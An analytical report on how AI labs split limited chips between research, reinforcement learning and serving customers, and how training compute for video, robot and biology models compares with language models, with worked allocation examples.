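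Companies' capacity to run agents would have grown 4.6-fold even if they had kept the same proportion of every type of chip for research, so the growth doesn't mean that they moved chips to inference. If a company's stock of chips improved at the world's rate but its agent traffic only tripled, it would have needed a smaller share of its chips for agents than before and could have shifted some to research.

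### What chip designs and orders reveal

Deloitte expects sales of specialised inference chips to rise from over $20 billion in 2025 to $50 billion or more in 2026, compared with at least $200 billion for general AI chips. On these figures, specialised chips would account for only about a fifth of combined sales, even though Deloitte attributes two-thirds of the compute to inference. Much of the inference must therefore run on chips that can also train models, so sales of specialised chips are a poor guide to spending on inference.

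Even the $50 billion may include chips used for both training and serving, because Deloitte's list of suppliers includes Google and Amazon. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* notes that Google trains its Gemini models on its TPUs, which Anthropic will also use, and that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the increase could be for training, serving or both.

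The same is true of the Nvidia chips that provide most of the world's capacity for agents. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports on the November 2026 round of an industry test of training speed, which added a test of reinforcement learning. Nvidia used 10,240 GB300s in that round, and Google used 8,192 of its latest TPUs. A company that orders GB300s can decide how to use them after they arrive, and can change that use later.

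Some newer designs are limited to inference, or to one half of it. Amazon's Trainium3SR system, available to a limited group of customers since 1 December 2026, uses the existing Trainium3 chip to read prompts and a new chip to write the responses. The new chip stores data in SRAM, a very fast type of memory built into the chip. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, the system raised the output of Amazon's programming model Ergo from about 400 tokens a second to as many as 2,200. Cerebras, whose chips also rely on SRAM, runs models for OpenAI. Nvidia took over much of the team behind a similar chip from Groq in a $20 billion deal.

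These designs are better evidence that companies expect to spend heavily on inference, since a chip built to generate tokens quickly is a poor choice for pre-training. They are also easy to miss in market statistics. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the usual figures for memory speed count only high-bandwidth memory, a separate component that Groq's chip doesn't have. Groq's chip is therefore left out of the 4.1-fold growth in memory speed, although it can move 150 terabytes of data a second.

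Orders for such chips still wouldn't show that spending was shifting from research to serving customers, because a lab could also use the chips to speed up rollouts in reinforcement learning.

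## Spending on video, simulated worlds, robots and biology

Companies can train models of video, robot movement or proteins on the same chips as language models, so chip orders don't show whether spending is shifting away from language models. Better evidence comes from the size of the largest training runs in each field, the decisions of companies that have had to choose between video and text, and what investors have funded.

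A video model generates moving pictures, usually from a written description. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to actions, and developers hope to use world models to train and control robots. A robot-control model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Protein and DNA models learn from biological sequences much as language models learn from text, and biologists use them to design molecules.

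### How far the largest runs are behind language

xAI's Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the fairest language model to compare with, because it came out in July 2025 and most estimates for other fields stop around then. The gaps below are in orders of magnitude, so a model with a gap of 2 used a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

| Field | Largest known run | Estimated FLOP | Gap to Grok 4 |
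|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Sora, Veo 2 or Veo 3 | above 10^25, very uncertain | at most 1.7 |
| Robot control | Cosmos, adapted with robot data | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.6 |
| Proteins and DNA | none found at 10^25 or more | below 10^25 | at least 1.7 |
| Still images | none found at 10^25 or more | below 10^25 | at least 1.7 |

The video figure is partly guesswork. Epoch AI started from Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported training compute was slightly under 10^25 FLOP. People who compared videos preferred those from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI judged that Sora and Veo 2 had probably each used more than 10^25 FLOP in training. Better data or methods could also explain why people preferred their videos.

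The gap between video and language was once smaller. Until early 2025, the largest language run in Epoch AI's data was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about five times the compute of a 10^25 FLOP video run. Grok 4 then used ten times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A video model would have needed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025 to keep the gap from growing, and Epoch AI's list gives no sign of one.

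Epoch AI finds that the largest robotics models typically use about 1% of the compute of leading models in other fields. The biggest recent run in its data was for a version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video-predicting model, that Meta adapted with recordings of robots. Most of that compute presumably went on the original video training. Specialist robot companies have used far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training π0.5, a model from the Californian startup Physical Intelligence, took 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Grok 4. At the prices and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, such a run would cost around $130,000.

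Epoch AI's trend line for robot control has risen about 4.4-fold a year since 2018. Epoch AI's figure for leading language models is similar, at fivefold a year, so the gap between the two has barely changed.

In August 2022 Google connected the language model PaLM to a robot and let it plan the robot's actions. Epoch AI counts all of PaLM's training towards that system, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as the largest language run of the time. No later robot system in the data, which runs to mid-2025, used as much, because robot developers had switched to smaller language and video models that could run faster.

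The gap in training compute between biology models and language models is probably widening. Epoch AI separates protein language models, which generate sequences, from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict a particular property like a protein's shape. Training compute for the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021. Specialised models use about a tenth as much compute, and theirs has grown 2.2-fold a year since May 2022. If training compute for language models grows fivefold a year, the gap widens each year by 0.13 orders of magnitude for protein language models and 0.36 for specialised models. These estimates are uncertain, since the range for protein language models is 2.0 to 6.0, which includes the growth rate for language models. Villalobos and Atanasov, also of Epoch AI, describe the same pattern as rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021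 followed by a notable slowdown.

A field's largest run is only a rough guide to its total spending, because a hundred companies could each be training a small model. But Grok 4 alone used about as much compute as 360 runs the size of the adapted Cosmos, and several other language runs were nearly as large as Grok 4.

### MiniMax, a company that spent heavily on video

The Chinese company MiniMax sells both language models and a line of video models called Hailuo. Its listing documents allow a rare estimate of how a developer split its training spending between the two. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training run of Hailuo 02 cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They estimate that this was about 40% of what MiniMax spent on the final runs of its 2025 models.

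The share could easily be higher. The final runs outside the Hailuo line cost about $17 million, so one video model may have cost as much as everything else MiniMax released that year. The estimates are medians of wide, skewed ranges, so they don't add up exactly, and a share between 40% and 55% is consistent with them.

At $2 per GPU-hour and a utilisation of 25%, $18 million pays for roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to the figure for Meta's Movie Gen, which suggests that a company with a research budget of $141 million could train a video model on the same scale. That budget would not have been enough to train a leading language model in 2025.

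Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, so its share of training costs was fairly close to its share of sales. Denain and Wu cite this to support their cost estimate, since companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. The two figures are therefore not entirely independent evidence that MiniMax matches spending to revenue. They also cover only one year, so they show that video can take a large share of a developer's training budget but not whether that share was growing.

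### OpenAI's withdrawal from video

OpenAI made the opposite choice, announcing on 24 March 2026 that it would shut down Sora. It had shown the first Sora model in February 2024 and released Sora 2 in September 2025, together with an app for making and sharing short videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but by January 2026 downloads had dropped by 45%. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

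OpenAI gave computing power as a reason for closing its Sora video app. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that the company cited growing demand for compute and trade-offs on products that use a lot of it. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman told employees the closure would free resources for the next generation of models. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date when other companies' software would lose access to the model.

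A chip shortage alone doesn't explain why OpenAI cut video, since it could have cut something else. Sora's falling downloads must have made it easier to cut. OpenAI also had other products that could make better use of the same chips, whereas MiniMax earned a third of its revenue from video.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives a fuller account in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He ranks two uses highest, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and says the company doesn't have enough compute even for those. He calls the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from GPT, which makes it hard to keep developing both. OpenAI kept image generation, which is popular in ChatGPT, because it runs on the GPT architecture and benefits from the same engineering.

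Some of the compute may have moved from video to language pre-training, which is the opposite of the shift this section is about. Brockman describes OpenAI's next model at the time, code-named Spud, as a new pre-trained base that drew on about two years of research. Axios reports that OpenAI had already finished Spud's initial development, so Spud can't have gained much from Sora's closure, and any pre-training that did benefit came later.

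Brockman divides models by how they work more than by what they produce. Sora is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, refining the whole video at once. GPT models generate one token after another. Both methods work on more than one kind of data. GPT can produce images, and several developers have built diffusion models for text. A diffusion language model typically starts with a passage of blanks and fills in many on each pass, which can make it faster than an ordinary language model. Such models still learn from large amounts of text, so a company that switched to them would still be investing in language pre-training, though its method and perhaps its serving costs would change.

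### What investors have paid for

While OpenAI was closing Sora, investors were putting large sums into startups that develop world models and robots.

| Company | What it develops | Raised in one round | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03bn | March 2026 |
| World Labs | Three-dimensional worlds | $1bn | February 2026 |
| Genesis AI | Robots and their models | $500m | November 2026 |
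| Rhoda AI | Robot control from video | $450m | March 2026 |
| Odyssey | World models | $310m | June 2026 |

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left Meta to start AMI Labs. ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before adding their money, although its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product soon. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, already sells Marble, a tool that turns text or images into 3D scenes. It plans to use its new money to expand into robotics and science, according to The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars*.

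The five rounds total about $3.3 billion. If the startups spend half of that on compute over two years, and the rest on salaries, robots, factories and data, their combined compute spending will be about $0.8 billion a year. That is under 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed for 2026. Other companies also work in the field, but even ten times as much spending would be well below OpenAI's.

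Money raised is also a poor guide to compute used. Half of Rhoda's $450 million would buy about 10^26 FLOP at the prices above, some 70 times the largest robot run in Epoch AI's data, so robot startups could evidently afford much larger training runs than the ones on record. Valuations are an even worse guide, because they reflect what investors think a company is worth rather than what it has to spend. The $1.48 billion figure for the Shanghai company Psibot in *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (Dina, 2026) is a valuation.

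Some of the investment also returns to the investors as spending on their chips and cloud services. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs, World Labs and Odyssey, all of which need chips. The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup* reports that Amazon also backs Odyssey, which uses Amazon's cloud and its Trainium chips. A chip maker may want such companies to exist because they will be customers, whether or not world models turn out to be better than language models.

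Funding rounds don't include what the large companies spend on their own work. Google funds Google DeepMind's Genie, a series of models that generate environments a user can move around in, and Nvidia funds its own development of Cosmos and a family of robot models called GR00T. Epoch AI's compute estimates for GR00T started small but roughly quadrupled, from 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in March 2025 to 5.8 × 10^23 in June.

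The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that commercial AI companies are investing significantly in the life sciences. It calls the recent progress of protein and genome models steady and incremental.

### Scaling outside text, and the shortage of robot data

Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't seem to be what stops robot models from becoming more general and dexterous. Psibot's founder expects robots to reach their "GPT-2 moment" in about two years. GPT-2 took only 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train in 2019, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the robot model π0.5 had already used more than 30 times that. The comparison is loose, but if compute were the obstacle, robots should have reached that point by now.

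The more likely obstacle is data. Under the Chinchilla formula, a company that can't get more data will soon gain little from making its model bigger. Text developers found trillions of tokens on the internet, but it had no comparable supply of records of physical movement, such as the forces and joint angles involved in folding a shirt.

If each hour of a robot's work yielded 100,000 useful tokens, it would take 150 million hours to collect 15 trillion tokens, about what a large language model might be trained on. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year would need seven and a half years. Limited robot data was one reason OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026).

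Companies are trying several ways around this. Rhoda first trains its models on hundreds of millions of internet videos to teach them how things move, then on a much smaller amount of robot data that links the predicted video to a particular robot's actions. In use, the system predicts the next moments as video, turns the prediction into movements, carries them out and observes the result within a few hundred milliseconds, according to Evertiq's *Rhoda raises $450 million to advance robotic intelligence* (2026). Genesis AI records people's hand movements with a glove and also runs its own simulator, according to Voss's *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (2026).

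If Rhoda's approach worked, it would significantly change where compute goes. Most of the computation would be pre-training, but on video instead of text.

It is less clear how reliably models improve with scale for video than for text. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) reports that simple behaviours such as object permanence (things continuing to exist while hidden) emerged in the first Sora as pre-training compute was scaled up. A developer can't use this observation to predict how much a run ten times larger would improve the next model. Results for robots are often hard to interpret for a different reason. NVIDIA (2025) reports that version N1.6 of GR00T beat N1.5 both in simulation and on real robots. The part that generates movements had twice as many layers, but NVIDIA also changed the data and the underlying vision-language model, so the gain can't be attributed to size.

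Proteins are closer to text. In April 2025 the startup Profluent announced scaling laws for its protein models similar to those for language models (Kahn 2025, *Biotech startup Profluent says it has discovered AI ‘scaling laws’*). Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counted about 7 billion protein sequences in the main databases, ten times as many as the largest models had used at the time. Between 2022 and 2023 the DNA databases grew by 31%, while databases of protein structures, which show a molecule's shape, grew by only 6.5%. A shortage of raw sequences therefore doesn't explain why biology training runs stayed small. Perhaps there are fewer customers, and a lower prediction error is worth little until a laboratory has made the protein and found that it works.

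### General models that control robots

Robot developers can also get around the shortage of robot data by using a model that learned most of what it knows from other kinds of data. They have done this on a small scale for years. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes the two main designs. A vision-language-action model starts from a model that handles images and text, then learns to output movements, while a world-action model starts from a video generator.

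These starting models are usually small. GR00T N1.6, for example, uses one with 2 billion parameters. The blogger ameliakmichael argues that progress in robotics has had little to do with progress in the largest language models because a small model can already understand a spoken command and recognise the objects on a table, and because robotics labs have put their effort into scaling their own models on their own data.

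In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could control a robot directly. They gave it no robot-specific training. At each step, the model received three camera images and the positions of the robot's two arms, then chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements. The model could make up to 100 decisions in each attempt.

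In 2,100 attempts at 42 simulated tasks, Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of 40 specialised robot models. Two other language models tested in the same way, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, succeeded 0.9% and 1.9% of the time. The test can't show whether OpenAI trained Astra on robot data, but the improvement over GPT-5.5 is very large either way.

| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra (%) | DM0.5 (%) |
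|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalisation to new conditions | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, its average would be 20.4% and DM0.5's 23.7%. Astra did well on tasks that required understanding, such as arranging digits to form the largest number. It succeeded at that in 60% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the best specialised model. But it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of attempts, while the best specialised model did so in 78.7%.

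The comparison also wasn't quite equal, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialised models did not have. Still, other tests point the same way. In a simulation study by Nvidia, an agent based on Astra succeeded in 74.8% of object-handling tasks and the best specialised model in 51%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports more than 2,000 further trials of Astra, some of them on real robots.

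*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) gives an economic reason to expect general models to beat models trained only on robot data. General models' abilities come from training on a massive scale, and matching that scale with robot data alone would be very expensive. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will pay for the next large language model whether or not it is used in robots. A robot company that uses the model gets the benefit of that pre-training and pays only for inference.

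OpenAI has acted on this argument. When it closed Sora in March, it said the research team would keep simulating the world to advance robotics. By November it had broken up its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. A spokesperson told Shao that OpenAI's researchers had thought at the start of the year that models like Sora were the best way to make progress on robots, but had changed their minds because of Astra. The company was also under pressure to cut costs, which may have made a single research team more attractive.

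### The case that text is not enough

Many researchers think general language models will reach a limit. Brockman considers the question settled and says text models will lead to artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports that LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both disagree. LeCun's criticism goes further than that of Hassabis, who sees world models as an important step towards general AI. Hassabis's view is compatible with also building large language models, as Google does.

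LeCun thinks a model that learns to predict words learns only about descriptions of the world. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns to predict what will happen next in an abstract summary of a scene, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. Oliver Cameron, a founder of Odyssey, similarly says that world models learn physics, body language and dynamics that language models can't capture.

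These researchers haven't yet been able to test the idea with nearly as much compute as GPT-6 used. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model that Meta built on LeCun's approach in 2025, used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what Grok 4 used. A fair test would need a much larger run, which the billion dollars AMI Labs has raised could pay for.

Astra's results partly support both sides. It now beats models trained only to deal with the physical world, which is evidence against the claim that a language model can't do so at all. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on unfamiliar games, reports that Astra worked out each game's rules and wrote them down compactly, in effect building its own world model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. But those games are abstract and wait for the player to move.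 Zhang and colleagues saw Astra miss when it tried to pick up an object moving on a conveyor belt.

If Astra fails at such tasks because it hasn't learned how contact, force and collisions work, LeCun is probably right that it needs a different kind of training. If it fails because its cameras show too little or it can't correct a movement quickly enough, better engineering might be sufficient. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests can't separate these explanations. *AgentRoboCritic* also finds that physical execution remains the bottleneck for general models, although it is optimistic about them.

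Using large language models to control robots has practical drawbacks. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the models are slow and run on distant servers, so the robot needs a constant connection. He still sees room for small specialised models that run on the robot's own computer. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics company, adds that robotics startups can learn from the data their machines produce in factories, which the language labs can't.

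Robots may end up using two models, a large general one that plans what to do and a small specialised one that moves the arm. Developers already build such systems. The specialised model could stay cheap to train because it wouldn't need much general knowledge. Most of the compute would then go on pre-training the general model and running it each time the robot had to make a decision.

Spending on language would also become harder to define. GPT-6 Astra takes in images as well as text, and Brockman says that focusing on the GPT series "doesn't just mean text", since it includes speech. If OpenAI added a billion hours of video to its next GPT model's training data, it would be investing heavily in video, but anyone comparing training runs by field would probably still classify the model as a large language model.

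## How labs divide a limited supply of chips in practice

Labs constantly decide how to use their chips, and OpenAI's closure of Sora was an unusually public example. A lab orders computing power long before it knows how many customers it will have. When the chips arrive, it divides them between research and serving customers, and it can later move many, but not all, of them from one use to the other.

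### Ordering chips before the customers arrive

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, Dario Amodei described the danger of ordering chips a year or more ahead, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's revenue was then about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion, and a company that counted on that growth would have to order about that much computing in advance. If revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A company that orders too little survives, but it loses sales and has less compute left for research.

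OpenAI ordered more aggressively and presented this to investors as an advantage. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim quotes an April 2026 memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, and planned to reach 30 by 2030. It estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 by the end of 2026. Kim thought Anthropic's caution would hurt it, and noted that Claude often stopped working because too many people were using it.

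Anthropic seems to have caught up faster than OpenAI expected. In August, Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that both companies would have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. A lab that has ordered too little compute can therefore make up much of the shortfall later, if it can afford the price.

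By November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, about $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. The rent on such chips is the same whatever the lab does with them, so it shouldn't affect how the lab divides them.

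### The value of the last chip

A lab gets the most from its chips when one more chip would be worth as much in research as in serving customers. If it would be worth more in serving, the lab should move chips from research until the two values are equal.

The value of a chip that serves customers is fairly easy to estimate. Dylan Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. At those rates, a lab that moved 100 megawatts from customers to research would give up as much as $5 billion in sales, far more than the $1–1.5 billion the capacity costs. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the lab would cut its least profitable work first.

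Research is much harder to value because it pays off later, if at all. Suppose a block of chips could earn $3 billion from customers this year, or support a research project that would earn $6 billion in two years if it worked. A lab that wants a 20% annual return would value the project at $2.1 billion if the chance of success were 50%, and at $3.1 billion if it were 75%. The decision therefore depends on the odds of success, which nobody can estimate that precisely.

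Amodei gives two reasons for a lab to avoid extreme splits. A lab that stopped training new models would soon fall behind and lose its customers. But research has diminishing returns. With a $100 billion compute budget, raising research from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by only 1.4, and Amodei thinks the extra $20 billion might do more good in serving customers or hiring engineers. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the lab has a target for the split, but that demand determines the actual split. If more customers come than expected, less compute is left for research and profits rise. If fewer come, the lab has plenty of compute for research but loses money.

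Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described how the company allocates compute in a May 2026 interview, transcribed as Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the company discusses the expected returns. It can then change the allocation at fairly short notice. But Anthropic sets a minimum amount of compute for model development and won't go below it, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. Rao didn't say how high the minimum is. Such a rule makes sense if managers don't trust their own estimates, since they can see the sales lost to research sooner than its benefits. The rule also limits the squeeze that Amodei described.

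A lab may not keep a promise to reserve compute for one kind of research. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to study how to control AI far more intelligent than people, it promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured at the time, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it received far less, through a general budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Greg Brockman has also said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard for OpenAI to launch features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*.

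### Which chips can change jobs

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The budget is shared in this way, but some chips suit some workloads better than others.

Pre-training relies most on fast connections between chips. Thousands of chips each process part of the same batch of text, then combine their results into one update before any of them can start the next batch. A slow connection holds up the whole run, so developers prefer chips on one site with a very fast network.

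A group of chips large enough to hold one copy of the model can generate rollouts or serve users without waiting for groups elsewhere. In RL, the group sends back its rollouts and receives new parameters from time to time. Older chips can do this work too if they have enough memory, though they may produce fewer tokens for the same electricity. RL also needs ordinary processors, for example to run the programs the model writes.

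Labs can move chips from pre-training to serving customers more easily than the reverse, because a cluster built for pre-training can also serve customers, while a collection of smaller sites can't easily take over a pre-training run.

A single training run can use a small part of a lab's capacity. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic pre-trained Mythos with less than 200 megawatts over about two months. For a lab with 2 gigawatts, that is less than 10% of capacity during the run and less than 2% over a year. He says that labs can't use all their chips for one run because separate sites are hard to coordinate and generating more rollouts doesn't always improve a model. By his estimate, a typical lab spends about 50% of its compute on research, 10% on developing the models it releases and 40% on inference, by which he mostly means serving. These are an outsider's round numbers, but they are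 consistent with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs use a small part of R&D compute.

Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips both for research and to serve customers. Rao says the software for this took years to build, and that a year or two earlier the company would have struggled to put a mixed delivery of chips to use quickly. Anthropic now tries to use each generation of chip for the work it does best, and some of the newest chips go to training or to the company's best and fastest models.

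The Chinese lab DeepSeek moves chips between uses every day. According to its own account from early 2025, reproduced by Atlas Cloud, it served users on all its machines during the daytime peak and moved some to research and training at night. If a lab has 100 machines and needs all of them for customers for 12 hours a day but only 40 for the other 12, it can use 60 for research every night, or 30% of its total machine time, without turning customers away. Small experiments and rollouts suit this schedule better than a large pre-training run, which would have to stop every morning.

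### Renting, rationing and resale

A lab that runs short can also rent more chips at short notice. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on costlier short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and gave this as one of two main reasons for the quarter's $567 million operating loss. The other was a $2 billion accounting charge for matching donations. If short-term compute cost twice as much as long-term compute, ordering the same chips in time would have saved $2.5 billion and turned the loss into a profit of about $1.9 billion.

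One of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceX, is also a competitor, because it bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs for $1.25 billion a month. Weeks later it agreed to rent Google about 110,000 for $920 million a month, according to Fortune (2026). That works out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour for Anthropic and $11.50 for Google. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because Google's includes other equipment and the chips may be of different generations. But both are well above the $1.50–3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for an older chip.

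SpaceX could charge so much partly because its chips were already running. Dylan Patel explains that most builders need a signed customer before they can borrow for a data centre, so they agree a price long before the chips arrive. SpaceX built first and sold when demand was high. The Next Web reports that Google called the SpaceX chips "bridge capacity" for surging demand from business customers. So even a company that designs its own AI chips can be temporarily short of them for a particular product.

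SpaceX is applying the last-chip rule in these contracts. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis used less than half of its capacity in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, so many of its chips were worth almost nothing to the company's own research. In August 2026 Musk renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he reportedly told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. But SpaceX hasn't given up research. It wrote in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its second Colossus site while renting out part of its capacity.

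Such rentals move compute from weaker developers to those that can earn more from it, and they can change the worldwide split between research and serving. If Anthropic serves customers with a chip that SpaceX would have used for training, the share of compute used for serving rises even though neither company has changed its priorities. Once the initial periods of Anthropic's contract end in early 2027, either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back if its own research became more valuable.

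When labs can't rent enough chips, they limit how much customers can use. Quotas like the ones Anthropic cut in 2026 mainly affect subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly price, so their extra use takes up chips without bringing in more money. Labs lose more money when they turn away businesses that pay per token. Rao said the SpaceX chips would help Anthropic expand, especially for consumers and heavy individual users, which suggests that the shortage had affected these customers most.

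### Models that work for the lab

A lab's own staff also compete with customers for inference. Rao says that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling the compute its employees use to run Claude. He justifies this use because it speeds up research. By May 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote more than 90% of the company's code, and the models also help researchers get more from each chip.

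Suppose a lab with 100 blocks of chips uses 50 for experiments and training, 40 for customers and 10 for its own agents. Moving the agents' 10 blocks to experiments and training would increase the compute for that work by 20%. The agents are a better use of the chips if they improve research by more than the extra compute would. That improvement is fairly small, because if each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, a 20% increase brings only about 8% of that gain.

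The agents also have to be worth more than the customers they displace, which is harder when serving is very profitable. Some of the return can come quickly. If the agents find a way to serve the same customers with 10% fewer chips, they free 4 of the 40 serving blocks, almost half as many as the agents use. The same improvement may also reduce the compute needed for rollouts.

The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence that the bar has been met. Code is only one input to research, and if researchers are already waiting for chips, writing experiments faster may just lengthen the queue. Anthropic nevertheless warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. If he is right,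 Anthropic would keep giving its own agents more compute even while customers were waiting.

Dylan Patel expects this to reduce serving's share over time. He argues that as each serving chip earns more, labs will put the profit into research instead of paying it to shareholders. He says this has already begun at Anthropic, because the company was adding more compute every month while its monthly revenue growth had levelled off. That is weak evidence, since lower prices can hold down revenue while customers use more chips. His argument also holds only if research gains value faster than serving does. If both become twice as valuable, the last-chip rule gives the same split as before.

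### Three cases in numbers

Suppose a lab has 100 blocks of chips for a year. It uses 30 for pre-training and 20 for RL, including the experiments for each, and 50 to serve customers. The last block in each use is worth $3 billion, so the lab has no reason to move any from one use to another.

Suppose also that doubling the number of blocks in one use halves the value of the last block. That block is then worth, in billions of dollars, 90 divided by the number of blocks in pre-training, 60 divided by the number in RL, or 150 divided by the number in serving. The best split makes these values equal, which happens when the lab divides its chips among the three uses in the proportions 90 : 60 : 150. This rule is closely related to the formula that minimises the combined cost of training and serving, but here the supply of chips is fixed. The best split changes if any one of the three numbers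 changes.

| Case | Pre-training | RL | Serving | Value of the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 20 | 50 | $3.0bn |
| Demand doubles | 20 | 13 | 67 | $4.5bn |
| RL becomes half as valuable | 33 | 11 | 56 | $2.7bn |
| Pre-training becomes twice as valuable | 46 | 15 | 38 | $3.9bn |

**Demand doubles unexpectedly.** With twice as many customers of every kind, serving's number rises from 150 to 300. The lab should move about 17 blocks from research to serving. This increases serving by only a third, so the lab still has to raise prices or turn customers away.

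Renting changes this result. If the lab can rent extra blocks for $3 billion each, it should rent 50, double its serving compute and keep research at 50 blocks. At $4 billion, it should rent only 12 or 13 and cut research to about 37. The price of short-term compute therefore determines how much research the lab should cut when demand surges. A fixed minimum for research also changes the split. If the lab refuses to go below 40 blocks and rents nothing, the last serving block is worth $5 billion and the last research block $3.75 billion. The lab accepts that loss because it doesn't trust its estimate of what the research block is worth.

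**RL returns flatten.** RL's number falls from 60 to 30, and the lab should move about 9 blocks out of RL, with about 3 going to pre-training and the rest to serving. If the RL chips are on scattered sites that can't join a pre-training run, all the freed blocks go to serving, which rises to 58 blocks.

An outsider who measured only inference would hardly notice the change. If rollouts take 70% of RL's chip time, serving and rollouts together went from 64 blocks at the start to about 63 in the case shown in the table. The lab has cut its research spending by more than a tenth, but most of the chips involved have just switched from generating rollouts to answering users. The best response may also differ if RL has flattened because the model is near its ceiling, in which case pre-training's number would rise as RL's fell.

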